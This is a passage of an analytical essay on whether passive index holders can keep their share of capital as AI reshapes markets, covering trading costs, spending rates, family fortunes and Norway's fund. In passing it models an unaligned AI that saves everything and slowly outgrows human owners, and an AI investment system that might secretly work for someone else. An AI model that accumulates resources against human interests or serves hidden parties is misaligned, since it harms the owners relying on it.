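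But hardly anyone can invest in Medallion. Renaissance removed its outside investors, kept the fund at around $10 billion and paid out the profits. It had to limit the fund's size somehow, because large trades move prices against the trader, so a strategy that earns a lot on a small sum earns less on a large one. A $10 billion fund that reinvested everything at 66% a year would reach about $250 trillion in twenty years, more than all the world's listed companies are worth. Renaissance's funds for outsiders are larger, trade more slowly and have done much worse. In 2020 Medallion gained about 76%, while the main fund for outsiders lost roughly 20%.

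The Medallion fund is the closest historical example of a much more capable machine investor sharing a market with index funds. For thirty years it took money from other traders while index investors kept earning the market return. But the size of the mispricings it traded on limited how much it could earn. A company that uses AI to build better products doesn't face that limit, so Medallion is weak evidence about AI-run firms.

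### How have AI investors done?

The oldest public record of AI-assisted stock picking comes from AIEQ, an exchange-traded fund that began choosing US shares in 2017 with the help of IBM's Watson system. It trailed the S&P 500 by a wide margin over its first seven years. The result is trustworthy in that the fund invested real money and its returns are measured after costs, but it covers only one fund, whose technology predates modern language models.

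Language models have since traded live. In its Alpha Arena contest in October and November 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and a DeepSeek model gained about 5%. The other four, from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, lost between 31% and 63%. Together the six lost 28% of their money.

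This contest is weak evidence because each model had a single run, and with borrowed money in a volatile market, a different fortnight could easily have produced a different winner. Newer models have since replaced all six. The contest also can't test indexing, because one side's gain in a futures contract is the other's loss, so there is no market portfolio to hold. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), by Haofei Yu and colleagues, is somewhat more informative. It gave 21 models live data on US shares and prediction markets for 50 days, and found that models with higher scores on a general chatbot ranking didn't trade better. Fifty days is still far too short to detect an edge of a few percentage points a year.

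The most impressive results come from back-tests, which apply a strategy to past data. In *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025), Ed deHaan and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on public information and used it to adjust the past portfolios of US mutual funds each quarter from 1990 to 2020. The human managers had beaten their benchmarks by about $2.8 million a quarter. The model's adjustments added another $17.1 million a quarter, and it outperformed 93% of the managers.

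The study used only information that was public at each date, so it avoids the most obvious form of hindsight. But nobody in 1990 had the methods or computing power to run this analyst, and if many investors had, their trades would have moved prices and removed much of the profit. The result suggests that past prices failed to reflect a lot of public information, but it doesn't show what an AI fund could earn now against rivals with the same tools.

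Back-tests of language models have a worse problem, because a model trained on text written up to 2024 may reproduce what that text says about the 2021 market instead of predicting it. *Profit Mirage* (2025) found that the returns of several trading systems built on language models largely vanished when they were tested on periods after the training data ended. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Weixian Li et al., 2025) tested published strategies on two decades of data and over a hundred shares. Most of the advantages that earlier papers had reported for a few shares over short periods shrank or disappeared. The models took too little risk in rising markets and too much in falling ones.

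Fund managers have been able to use capable language models since about 2023, and ordinary scorecards offer some indirect evidence of the effect. The share of large-company funds that trailed the S&P 500 was 60% in 2023, 65% in 2024, 79% in 2025 and 67% in the first half of 2026, all within the range of the previous two decades. If AI has made managers better, it hasn't helped most of them beat the index. We would expect this if their competitors improved at the same time, so the figures don't measure how good the tools are.

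### Why the growth of index funds is not evidence

Index funds' share of fund assets mostly reflects how many investors have switched to them, though it is sometimes cited as proof that passive wealth keeps pace or even gains. The share passed 30% in 2015, according to the Morningstar figures mentioned earlier, and was above half by early 2024.

Suppose index funds hold 400 and active funds hold 600, and both return 10% in a year. The totals become 440 and 660, so index funds still have 40%. If customers then move 60 from active funds to index funds, index funds have 500 out of 1,100, or about 45%. Their share rose because the new customers brought wealth with them, so people who were already in index funds are no richer relative to anyone else than they were before.

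Better returns could also raise index funds' share, but slowly. If index funds had started with 30% in 2015 and earned 10% a year while active funds earned 9%, with no money moving between them, they would have had about 32% nine years later. Nearly all the rest of the rise must have come from customers moving or adding money.

Index funds' share of fund assets could also fall sharply if half their customers left, yet a holder who stayed would still earn the market return. We can tell whether a fixed pool of passive wealth keeps its share by following a single investment and comparing its return with the market's. The shortfall is small for the cheapest broad funds. Swedroe notes that some charge only a few basis points a year and at least one charges nothing. At 3 basis points, a holder who started with 1% of the market covered by the index and reinvested everything would still have about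 0.985% after fifty years.

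## What must a passive holder do to keep its share as firms come and go?

That calculation compares a fund with its index, but the companies in an index change, so a passive holder has to trade to stay in proportion. Pedersen, a finance professor who also works for the investment firm AQR, used this point to correct Sharpe in 2018. If passive holders get worse prices than active investors in these trades, they fall slightly behind each time.

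### What happens to an investor who never trades?

Suppose someone bought every share on the major US stock exchanges in 1926, and then never bought a new share, sold one back to a company or reinvested a dividend. Pedersen calculates that after ten years this inactive investor owned only about 60% of the market. By the 2010s the investor owned a little under 10%, mostly through large, old companies such as General Electric and Coca-Cola. The investor's share fell by about 5% a year in the first decade and a little over 2% a year afterwards. Some of the later fall probably comes from a change in the data, because the standard database covered only the New York Stock Exchange until 1962, and then added two other exchanges full of existing companies.

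In the three-firm market, the firms are worth 600, 300 and 100, and a holder owns 1% of each, worth 10 in total. A fourth firm worth 250 then joins the market, and the first firm sells new shares worth 150 to other people. The market is now worth 1,400, so a holder who does nothing still has 10 but owns only 0.71% of the market. To get back to 1%, the holder would need to invest 4 in new money, with 2.5 going to the fourth firm and 1.5 to the first firm's new shares.

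Dividends are the obvious source of that money. Spending a dividend doesn't by itself reduce a holder's fraction of a company, because every owner gets the same payment per share. But the holder's share of the market shrinks when other owners use their dividends to buy the new shares.

A holder with no new money can sell a little of each old firm to buy some of the fourth. The holder is then passive again, but with a smaller share, 0.71% of everything. Whether this is a loss depends on where the additions came from. If the fourth firm was already worth 250 as a private company, the holder's share of all capital didn't change on the day it listed, though the holder missed any earlier growth. The 150 did reduce the holder's share, because it came from other people's saving. So the fall to 60% probably overstates how much poorer the 1926 investor became relative to everyone else. The investor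 also had ten years of dividends to spend.

### How much trading does a passive holder need?

From 1926 to 2015, changes in the number of shares averaged 7.6% of the US market's value a year. New listings, later share sales by listed companies, delistings and buybacks made up 5.3 percentage points of this, and new listings alone made up 1.2. Most of the rest came from changes such as mergers, which may not require the holder to trade.

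Companies also paid out about 4.2% a year in dividends. Pedersen's cost estimates imply that later share sales came to about 3% a year, so dividends roughly equaled the cost of all the new shares a passive holder had to buy. On these figures, a holder who reinvested every dividend could have roughly kept its original share of the market without putting in other savings.

Holding bonds takes much more trading, about 20% a year, because they mature and issuers replace them. S&P 500 funds often report turnover above 3%. US funds report the lower of their purchases and sales, so these funds' total trading is at least twice the reported figure.

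### How does a forced trade lose money?

When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it usually sets the price too low. The average discount in the US has been 10–20% over long periods. A passive holder who waits until the shares start trading misses the discount.

Applying for shares in the offering helps passive holders only a little, because informed investors compete with them for the good shares and leave them the bad ones. Suppose two companies each offer shares at a total price of 100. One company's shares are worth 130 and the other's 90, and informed investors can tell which is which. Passive holders own 30% of the market, so they apply for 30 of each. Informed investors apply for 170 of the good shares and none of the bad ones. Applications for the good shares total 200, so everyone gets half of what they asked for. The passive holders gain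 4.5 on their 15 of good shares and lose 3 on their 30 of bad ones, for a net gain of 1.5, while the informed investors gain 25.5. To own 30% of the good company's shares, the passive holders must then buy the other half of that stake at the full price.

Pedersen multiplies new listings of 1.2% a year by a typical discount of 15% to get a cost of about 18 basis points a year. This estimate is somewhat high because it assumes that the passive holder misses the whole discount and that every new listing is an IPO. Listed companies that sell more shares offer a smaller discount of about 2%, which adds about 6 basis points.

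Funds that track a narrower index have an extra cost. When a company joins the S&P 500, every fund that follows the index has to buy it, and other traders can buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price. The economist Antti Petajisto found that shares joining the index rose by an average of 8.8% between the announcement and the day of the change, and shares leaving it fell by 15.1%. He estimated that such moves cost S&P 500 funds at least 21–28 basis points a year, and funds tracking the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, at least 38–77. Companies leave the Russell 2000 when they grow too large as well as when they shrink, so its funds trade more. A fund that holds the whole market avoids most of this cost because it already owns the companies that move between indexes.

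### Have these costs fallen?

Petajisto's figures come mostly from the 1990s and early 2000s, when the price jumps were unusually large. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2024) reports that the average jump for a company joining the S&P 500 rose from 3.4% in the 1980s to 7.4% in the 1990s, then fell to 5.2% in the 2000s and below 1% in the 2010s (0.3% in the version published in 2025). The price drop for companies leaving the index also almost disappeared.

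This is surprising, because index funds were growing, so they had to buy a larger part of each new company. It is partly because over 70% of additions to the S&P 500 now come from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, up from about half in the 1990s, so funds that track that index sell while S&P 500 funds buy. Shares of companies that joined from outside that index still jumped by 5.4% in the 2010s. But Greenwood and Sammon think the main change is that other institutions learned to have shares ready to sell. Index funds now buy 7–8% of a company when it joins, yet the total held by institutions hardly changes. After allowing for companies that switch index, they estimate that a given purchase's effect on the price has fallen by a factor of about 20.

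The jump may have partly returned since. Arnott and Wu (2026), in *The Active Side of Indexing*, looked at changes to the S&P 500 from July 2021 to May 2024. The 38 additions beat the market by 3.7% before the funds bought them, then trailed it by 11.3% over the following year. Moderna, for example, beat the market by 30 points between the announcement and the change, then trailed it by 40.5 points over the next year. However, the 29 companies that S&P chose to remove also trailed the market, by 11.9% in the year after they left, so the funds wouldn't have done better by keeping them.

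The sample is small and covers an unusual few years, and Arnott's firm sells rival indexes. He and two colleagues had earlier estimated the cost at about 25 basis points a year for 1989–2017, close to Petajisto's figure.

### Do index funds buy at the wrong time?

The economists Marco Sammon and John Shim reached the highest cost estimates by studying all the trades index funds make when companies' share counts change. Alpha Architect's *The Hidden Costs of Index Replication* summarizes an early version of their work, which covered 1981 to 2023. Companies tend to sell shares when the price is high and buy them back when it is low. An index fund has to take the other side of these trades, so it trades against the people who know most about each company. These trades come to less than 10% of a fund's assets a year, but the shares that funds bought returned about 4 percentage points a year less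 than the shares they sold. Multiplying the two gives a cost of up to 40 basis points a year.

Sammon and Shim found that a fund that adjusted its holdings once a year instead of every quarter would have earned 25 basis points more a year, though the difference ranged from −2 to 51 across decades. In the 2026 version of their paper, whose abstract Alpha Architect reprints, they estimate that rebalancing costs indexes 46–69 basis points a year and that slower indexes could save about 50.

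These figures matter less for a holder's share than they appear to. Suppose a company is really worth 1,000 and has 100 shares, but the market price is 12 a share instead of 10. The company sells 20 new shares at 12 and raises 240, so it is now worth 1,240, or 10.33 a share. A passive holder with one share buys another 0.2 for 2.40. Their 1.2 shares are worth 12.40, which is the 10 they had before plus the 2.40 they paid. Their gain as an owner of the company offsets their loss from buying its overpriced shares. They lose only if they pay more than the other buyers did. For instance, if they have to buy from a trader at 13, they lose 0.20.

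An owner who bought none of the new shares would have gained 0.33, and Sammon and Shim's slower index is closer to this owner. But somebody has to own the new shares, and if those shares do badly, the average active investor loses as much as a fund that holds the whole market, for the reason Sharpe gave. So most of the cost that Sammon and Shim measure is probably a gap between index funds and a more patient investor, not between index funds and everyone else. The estimates based on IPO discounts and on price jumps before funds buy are a better guide for someone trying to keep a constant share of the market.

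### What would these losses do to a holder's share?

A reasonable middle estimate of the loss is 25 basis points a year, which is close to the total of Pedersen's two costs and within Petajisto's range for the S&P 500. The table shows how much of the original share is left at different rates of loss, assuming the holder reinvests everything and the loss is measured against all owners combined.

| Loss a year | Left after 25 years | Left after 100 years | Time to lose half |
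|---|---|---|---|
| 10 basis points | 98% | 90% | 693 years |
| 25 basis points | 94% | 78% | 277 years |
| 50 basis points | 88% | 61% | 138 years |
| 250 basis points | 53% | 8% | 27 years |

With an annual fee of 25 basis points, a holder who starts with 1% of the market has 0.78% after a century. That loss is slow by the standards of a human life, but about eight times as fast as with a fee of 3 basis points.

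The last row illustrates what would happen if AI systems made it so easy to found and close companies that firms appeared and vanished ten times as fast as they do now, and the cost of staying in proportion also rose tenfold. The holder would lose half its share in about 27 years. An inactive holder would be down to about 60% of its original share after one year at ten times the pace of 1926–1936.

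Costs might not rise in proportion, however. Pedersen has a simple model of a market in which passive holders buy only the companies in an index. Their buying makes those companies more expensive than otherwise identical companies outside it, by

price gap = *γθ* / (*r* + *d* + *u*)

Here *θ* is the fraction of the index companies that passive holders own, *γ* measures how much risk the shares carry and how strongly active investors dislike it, and *r* is the interest rate. Each year a fraction *d* of index companies leave the index and a fraction *u* of outside companies join it. The gap is smaller when companies join and leave faster, because investors won't pay much extra for membership that will soon end.

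In his example, *d* and *u* are both 2%, index companies cost 12% more than the others, and active investors beat passive ones by 0.49 percentage points a year. Raising both rates to 20% in the same equations cuts the price difference to 1.6%. Passive holders then trade ten times as often but lose much less on each trade, so the active investors' advantage falls slightly, to about 0.43 points. The model leaves out many costs, but it shows that faster turnover need not be more expensive. The S&P 500 offers some support for this, since the price jumps shrank as the trades became larger and more routine.

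The model doesn't cover IPOs, where the cost to passive holders could well rise. If new listings rose from 1.2% of the market a year to 12% and the IPO discount stayed at 15%, passive holders could lose 1.8 percentage points a year. The discount exists partly because some buyers know more about a new company than others do. If AI tools let many investors value a new company easily, they would bid up its price and the discount would shrink. If only a few investors could judge an AI-run firm, the discount would probably grow.

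Faster traders would be a smaller problem, because a trader doesn't need superhuman speed to profit from a purchase that everyone can predict weeks ahead. Alpha Architect also reports a study of ten US indexes by Kaitlin Hendrix, Jerry Liu and Trey Roberts. On the days when funds had to buy, the prices of added stocks rose by an average of 9 basis points in roughly the last ten seconds of trading. Over the preceding twenty trading days, prices had already moved against the funds by more than 4%.

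### Who makes the remaining decisions?

The owner of an index fund does not have to judge companies, but somebody still has to decide which index to follow, when to trade and how much risk to take.

The index provider decides which companies to include. A company generally needs a market value of about $18 billion and recent profits to join the S&P 500, among other conditions, but a committee chooses from those that qualify. In June 2026, SpaceX listed its shares after asking for faster entry to the main indexes. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO sparks debate over index rules as AI giants reshape markets* describes how Nasdaq changed its rules to let SpaceX into the Nasdaq 100 within a month, while S&P kept it out of the S&P 500 for now. Owners of funds tracking the two indexes therefore had different stakes in one of the world's largest new companies, though few had made any decision about it. Index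 providers will face the same choice if Anthropic and OpenAI list, as many investors expect.

Index fund managers can choose when to trade, but most buy at the closing price on the day the index changes, because that keeps the fund's return almost identical to the index's. They could often get a better price by trading earlier or later, but Arnott and Wu argue that this isn't worth the risk to a manager's career. Investors may leave a fund whose return strays from the index's, but hardly anyone notices a poor price when the index's return reflects it too.

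The owner has to decide how much to hold in shares and how much in safer assets. Pedersen points out that this is an active choice even for someone who otherwise holds everything in proportion. A bad choice can be expensive, and so can a sensible rule if others can predict it. For example, many pension funds sell shares and buy bonds on a regular schedule to keep a fixed mix of the two. Campbell Harvey and others estimate that such institutions lose about $16 billion a year this way, largely because faster traders act first, according to Bloomberg's *Duke’s Cam Harvey pegs cost of portfolio rebalancing at $16B* (2025).

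### Why is a fixed rule easy to delegate?

An owner can check an index fund without understanding any of the companies in it. The index's return is public and so is the fund's, and the two should differ by little more than the fee. Suppose the yearly difference between them normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. To detect a fund that is losing an extra 0.25 points a year, the owner needs

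*T* = (2 × 0.05 / 0.25)² = 0.16 years

of results, or about two months. By the same formula, it took 100 years to confirm that an active manager had an edge of 1 point.

The check works because the rule specifies exactly what the fund should hold. An owner who tells an AI system to make as much money as it safely can has no such standard to check it against. If the system earns 8% in a year when the market returns 10%, the owner can't easily tell whether it was unlucky, incompetent or working for someone else. An index fund is therefore much safer than such a system for a person who wants to stop paying attention for a long time.

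But the owner checks only whether the fund followed the rule, and the rule itself may be expensive. Until October 1989, S&P announced changes to the S&P 500 after the market closed, and they took effect at that day's closing price. Funds couldn't trade until the next day, when prices had already moved, so their losses showed up as a gap between the fund and the index. Since then S&P has announced changes in advance, so funds can buy at the same price the index uses, and the gap has almost vanished. Arnott and Wu note that the cost remains, but it now lowers the index's return too, so comparing the fund with the index no longer reveals it.

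Owners could avoid some of this cost without giving up the check. A whole-market fund doesn't have to trade when a company moves from one index to another, and its owner can still compare it with a published index. A fund could also follow a published rule to wait a year before it buys newly issued shares, but its holdings would be out of proportion to the market while it waited. That hardly matters when new listings are 1.2% of the market a year, but at ten times that rate the fund would be missing about a tenth of the market.

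## How do saving and spending change a holder's share?

The estimates of trading costs above assume that the holder reinvests every dividend. People who live off their capital can't do that, and spending 3% of it a year reduces their share by about twelve times as much as the 25 basis points an index fund loses through its trades.

### The share equation

Suppose everyone's capital earns the same return *r* over a year. At the end of the year, a holder spends a fraction *c* of what they have and loses a fraction *f* to fees, taxes and trading costs. All owners together take out an average fraction *a*. Meanwhile outsiders, such as workers who save their wages, acquire new claims worth a fraction *n* of all capital. Then

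new share = old share × (1 + *r*)(1 − *c* − *f*) / ((1 + *r*)(1 − *a* + *n*))

The market return appears on both the top and the bottom, so it cancels. When the other percentages are small, what remains is approximately

yearly change in share = (*a* − *c*) − *f* − *n*

The average *a* includes the fees and taxes that other owners pay, since that money leaves their capital too. If the recipients invest it, it counts as part of *n*.

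For example, suppose a holder owns 100 out of a total of 10,000, or 1%. The market returns 10%, so the holder has 110 and the total is 11,000. The holder spends 3% and pays 0.1% in costs, which leaves 106.59. Owners on average spend 1%, and outsiders add claims worth 0.9%, so the total is now 10,989. The holder's share has fallen from 1% to 0.97%. If it keeps falling by 3% a year, it halves in about 23 years.

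If capital had doubled that year instead of growing by 10%, the holder would have ended with 193.8 out of 19,980, which is also 0.97%. So fast growth doesn't by itself shrink the share of a holder who earns the market return, but it does shrink the share of someone who earns less. A person whose savings account pays 2% in a year when the market returns 10% loses about 7% of their share before spending anything.

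In this example, the holder can keep a constant share only by spending nothing, because the average owner's 1% barely covers the costs and the outsiders' claims.

### Spending a fixed sum

The equation treats spending as a percentage of capital, but many people spend a fairly fixed sum. Suppose someone with $1 million spends $30,000 every year, while other owners spend nothing and there are no costs or new claims. If the market returns 5%, it takes $600,000 of the holder's capital to fund this spending forever. The other $400,000 can grow with the market, so the holder's share gradually falls toward 40% of its starting level.

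A holder with $1 million who spends a fixed $30,000 a year needs only $30,000 of it to cover all future spending if the return is 100% a year, and so keeps 97% of their original share. At a 3% return, the whole million is needed to fund the spending, so the holder's wealth stays constant while their share shrinks towards zero. In general, someone who starts by spending a fraction *c* of their wealth each year and never raises the amount keeps 1 − *c*/*r* of their share, provided the return *r* is larger than *c*. Very fast growth would therefore help people who were content with a fixed standard of living to keep their share.

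People may not be content with that. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) asks how many of us would be happy with the typical standard of living of even fifty years ago. If people's spending rises in line with their wealth, the percentage version of the equation is the right one.

### Humans beside patient owners

An AI-run firm that reinvests all its profits doesn't take anything from its shareholders, because their shares become more valuable. Their share of capital shrinks when they sell some of their stock to pay for food or holidays and a more patient owner buys it. That owner could be a frugal billionaire, a charitable trust or, if the law allowed it, an AI system that owned property itself.

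Christiano starts with humans owning 99% of resources and unaligned AI owning 1%. Suppose the humans spend 3% of their capital a year, the AI spends nothing, and both earn the same return.

| Years | Humans' share of capital | Yearly fall, as a percentage of that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 95.6% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 82.5% | 0.5% |
| 150 | 50.7% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 18.3% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.1% | 3.0% |

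The humans' share falls slowly at first because they own almost everything, which keeps their spending rate close to the average. As the AI's share grows, the average spending rate falls and the humans' share shrinks faster. They would get little warning, since they still own more than 95% after fifty years. If they spent 1% of their wealth a year instead of 3%, the AI would take about 450 years to catch up with them rather than 150.

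Trammell makes a similar argument about patient and impatient people. In today's economy, saving by the rich partly limits the inequality it creates. Extra machines are less useful when there are too few workers to operate them, so heavy saving lowers the return on capital and raises wages. Once AI and robots can do all the work, this limit disappears. Inequality would then stop growing only if everyone faced the same tax rate, avoided shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

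Even a stable outcome would be very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell suggests that the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, while the highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But he expects saving rates to keep differing, because the rich have historically saved more than the poor. In that case, the people who persistently save the most end up with almost everything. Anyone who spends heavily can't rebuild their share, because there are no longer any wages to save.

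The loss of wages lowers *n* in the share equation. As in Christiano's 2014 model, this protects people who already own capital but shuts out people who don't.

Trammell expects owners to respond by restricting their heirs, for instance with trusts that stop them from spending the money quickly. He also expects charitable foundations to gain. US foundations generally have to pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, but he thinks this would hardly matter if returns were many times higher than 5%. The payout would hardly slow a foundation's growth at such returns, but it would still reduce its share. Relative to owners who spend nothing, a foundation that pays out 5% a year loses half its share in about 14 years, whether the return is 5% or 100%.

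A government could use the same effect to limit inequality. Trammell suggests a minimum spending rate for individuals, which would keep the wealth of the most patient from outgrowing everyone else's. He says a maximum rate might also be necessary, to keep people from using up the assets they and their heirs depend on.

### Would AI advisers freeze everyone's share?

Some people expect shares to stop changing altogether. Scott Alexander discusses this view in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an Astral Codex Ten post responding to an essay from the blog No Set Gauge. The essay argues that AI will take over all labour, including founding companies, so nobody will be able to become rich through work. Everyone will have roughly equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return. Whoever is rich when this happens will stay rich, and so will their descendants.

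In the share equation, this argument means that everyone has the same *r* and that *n* is close to zero, but it doesn't explain why everyone would spend the same fraction of their capital. Trammell also assumes that everyone eventually gets the best AI advice they can afford, and still concludes that savers' share of wealth grows. The two views therefore differ on how much people spend, and better AI advice doesn't settle which is right.

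Very fast growth might keep saving and spending from changing shares much for a while, because fixed sums would soon be tiny relative to total wealth. Alexander imagines investments growing about 1,000-fold a year and a basic income of $50,000. Someone who saves half of that income has $25 million a year later, while a person who started with $1 billion has $1 trillion. He offers this as a way for new inequalities to arise between thrifty and unthrifty people, but the saver still has one forty-thousandth of the billionaire's wealth, the same as before. Another $25,000 saved in the second year would add only a thousandth as much to the saver's share as the first $25,000 did. The billionaire would have to spend $30 billion that year to use up 3% of their wealth.

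Shares of wealth would probably stay nearly constant during extremely fast growth if people spent money mainly on living well. They would start to diverge again once growth slowed, or if the rich found ways to spend in proportion to their wealth, for example on politics or colonizing space.

Alexander has other doubts about frozen shares. He thinks it "pretty likely" that voters would tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats heavily enough to create equality. A tax that every owner pays at the same rate wouldn't do this directly, because it raises *a* and *f* by the same amount. The tax has to fall more heavily on large fortunes, or the government has to give the proceeds to people with less capital. Alexander also considers whether the rich might have so many children that their fortunes break up, but points out that some would choose not to.

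### What happened to large family fortunes?

Forbes has listed the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982. Arnott and colleagues followed the families on the first list until 2014, in a paper written to refute Piketty's claim that inherited wealth tends to concentrate. Only 69 of the 297 families (23%) still had a member on the list in 2014. Zheng (2021) reports a similar figure for 2018, when 20% of the people on the original list had family on the current one.

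Arnott and colleagues find that the fortunes grew about sixfold, or 5.9% a year, including estimates for the families that dropped off. A portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds would have grown 28-fold, or 11% a year, if its owner had paid no tax and spent nothing.

Other owners also spent money and paid taxes, so total American wealth grew more slowly than that portfolio, and the families' share of it did not fall by 5% a year. Their fortunes roughly kept up with US gross domestic product, which grew between five and six times over the same period. They probably still lost some share of total wealth, because rising stock and bond prices made wealth grow faster than GDP.

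According to the paper, the families on any year's list owned, on average, less than half of the list's wealth 23 years later, so their share fell by about 3% a year. This is the same rate as in the worked example, but here it applies to their share of the fortunes on the list, which always consists of whoever is richest at the time. A family could keep exactly 0.1% of American wealth and still own a smaller share of the list's wealth because newcomers had built larger fortunes.

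*Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez, 2023) divides the change in the richest group's share of wealth into the growth of its existing members' fortunes relative to the economy, the effect of people overtaking each other, and the effect of deaths and population growth. Only the first corresponds to the share equation. *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (Gomez, 2016) attributes more than half of the rise in top US wealth shares since 1983 to differences in how fast individual fortunes grew, which let some people displace others. The richest Americans' share of wealth can therefore rise while many old fortunes fall behind.

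### Spending, taxes, heirs and poor returns

An index fund can protect a family from choosing bad investments but not from spending too much, so it matters why these families fell behind the portfolio. Arnott and colleagues list ten causes, including taxes, charity, legal fees, large families and foolish investments, but their data don't measure each one separately.

With dividends reinvested and no tax, money in the S&P 500 would have grown about 40-fold from 1982 to 2014, or about 12.2% a year. If the owner had spent every dividend, it would have grown 18-fold, or 9.5% a year. Even the 69 surviving families, which are the successful ones, grew their wealth only 13-fold, or 8.3% a year.

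The families must have lost the rest through a mix of further spending, gifts, taxes and investments that did worse than the S&P 500. Poor returns could well explain much of the loss, since many fortunes begin as a stake in a single company, but we can't tell how much from the totals. Those returns could also reflect a reasonable preference for safer assets, which did worse than shares over this period.

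Dividing a fortune among heirs reduces each person's share of wealth but not the family's total share. If each holder has two heirs and a generation lasts 30 years, each person's share falls by about 2.3% a year. Division can still remove a family from the Forbes list. In 2014 an individual needed about $1.5 billion to qualify, so a family with $10 billion divided equally among ten heirs would not have appeared. The du Ponts had 25 places on the first list and none from 1999 onwards, which division may partly explain.

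Whether giving to charity reduces a holder's share depends on how the holder is defined. The Rockefellers' wealth on these lists fell by 97% between 1918 and 2014 relative to average American income, and part of the money went to charity. The heirs lost that money, but in Christiano's 2014 model a holder is a set of values, so money in a foundation that still pursues the donor's aims still belongs to the same holder.

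The richest families may now be keeping their places for longer. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, grouped members of the list into families and compared the ranks of the top 200 five years apart. The correlation between the two sets of ranks, which would be 1 if no family changed rank, rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to over 0.7 after 2010. Far fewer new families also entered the top 50 and top 100. Fernholz and Hagler note that Forbes may have become better at tracking the same people. If the change is real, the older losses overstate how fast a large fortune now declines.

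### University endowments

Universities have no heirs, so their endowments are a cleaner test of investment returns. According to Trammell, Piketty found that the largest US endowments earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size. Piketty attributes this to large funds being able to hire better managers and choose from more investments.

Large owners didn't earn the same return as small ones, which counts against the frozen-shares view, at least for the past. But this difference in returns doesn't show that endowments kept their share of wealth. An endowment that spends 5% a year while the average owner spends 1% has to beat the market by about 4 percentage points a year to offset its higher spending. Donations can also hide the effect of spending, since an endowment that receives enough new money will grow even if its original capital is losing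 share.

### Norway's spending rule

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, invests the state's income from oil and gas. It has about $2.2 trillion, and Shepparton News reports that it owns on average 1.5% of all listed shares. Like a passive holder, it invests broadly, though its managers make some active choices.

The government's guideline is to spend, over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* gives this expected return as 4% when the rule began in 2001 and 3% since the 2018 budget. Spending has recently been a little lower, at 2.6% of the fund in 2025, according to the Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026). For 2027 the government has proposed 2.7%, or 608.4 billion kroner, Solsvik and Wagner (2026) report in *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus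 Staatsfonds entnehmen*.

The rule protects the fund's purchasing power rather than its share of the world's capital. *Key figures*, published by the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, puts the average return from 1998 to 2025 at 4.3% a year after inflation and costs. A fund that earned 4.3%, spent 2.7% and received no new money would grow by 1.6% a year. It could last forever and still lose share if other owners spent less or outsiders created enough new claims.

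Norway has avoided this problem so far because its fund receives new money. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strong return in 2025* reports that 319 billion kroner more came in than went out that year, after costs, or about 1.6% of the fund's value at the start of the year. Norway was still a net saver in 2025, thanks to oil income that few people who live off their capital have, so the fund's growth isn't evidence that a holder can spend nearly 3% a year and keep a constant share.

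Saving has mattered much more to the fund than skilful investing. European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* (2026) reports an official estimate that active management has made the fund 400–600 billion kroner larger. The government has proposed withdrawing more than that in 2027 alone. Spending would also be hard to cut, because the fund pays for about 27% of Norway's central government budget.

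Norway's rule would be risky in a fast-growing AI economy because it ties spending to the expected return. Suppose the return after inflation rose to 30% a year and the government spent all of it. The fund would stay the same size while the world's capital grew by up to 30% a year, so it could lose half its share in under three years. If the government instead kept spending 3% of the fund each year, and other owners spent 1% of their capital, the fund would take about 34 years to lose half its share, however fast the economy grew.

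## Can a passive holder own new firms before most of their growth is over?

Holders control how much they spend, but not how much of the economy's growth happens in firms they aren't allowed to buy. In the share equation, the gains of those firms' founders and early backers are part of *n*, the claims that outsiders acquire.

These gains are the main reason Beren thinks nobody can index an economy during a technological revolution. He points out that even within Silicon Valley, nobody can buy shares in every start-up. The venture capital funds that come closest are hard for outsiders to get into, and a saver who invests in them through a pension fund pays a chain of intermediaries. New firms may also need very little outside money. Many nineteenth-century manufacturers borrowed enough for one mill and built the next from its profits, so they never had to sell shares to outsiders.

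### Why do founders keep so much?

Owners can capture all the value their capital makes possible only if they charge each user exactly what it is worth to that user. Beren thinks feudal landlords came close, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield and landlords could set the rent to match. They couldn't do the same to a factory owner, who knew much more than they did about what a factory would earn.

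Suppose ten founders each need to raise 50. One will build a firm worth 1,000 and the other nine will fail, but nobody can tell which. Each venture is worth 100 on average, so competing investors fund each one in exchange for half of it. They put in 500 in total and get back half of the successful firm, which is worth 500. The successful founder keeps the other 500. The investors' share of the capital has fallen from all of it to half, even though they made no mistakes.

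Better information wouldn't help the investors here, although Beren blames this kind of loss on uncertainty. They lose out because good founders are scarce and money is plentiful. If everyone knew which founder would succeed, investors would compete to fund that founder and settle for 5% of the firm. The founder would keep 950, while the investors would have the same 500 as before.

Beren similarly says in a footnote that few people had the skills to become industrialists, while many landowners could rent them a site. But an AI founder may be easy to copy. If thousands of equally good copies needed money, they would compete for it, and investors could keep nearly all the gains. Beren also expects rapid growth to make capital scarce and its returns high, which should improve investors' terms.

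### How fast would leakage shrink a holder's share?

Beren calls it "essentially mathematically impossible" for existing owners to keep their position unless they capture all new value. If they lose 1% of their remaining share to newcomers in each round, they have 99% of their original share after one round, just under half after 69 and about 37% after 100.

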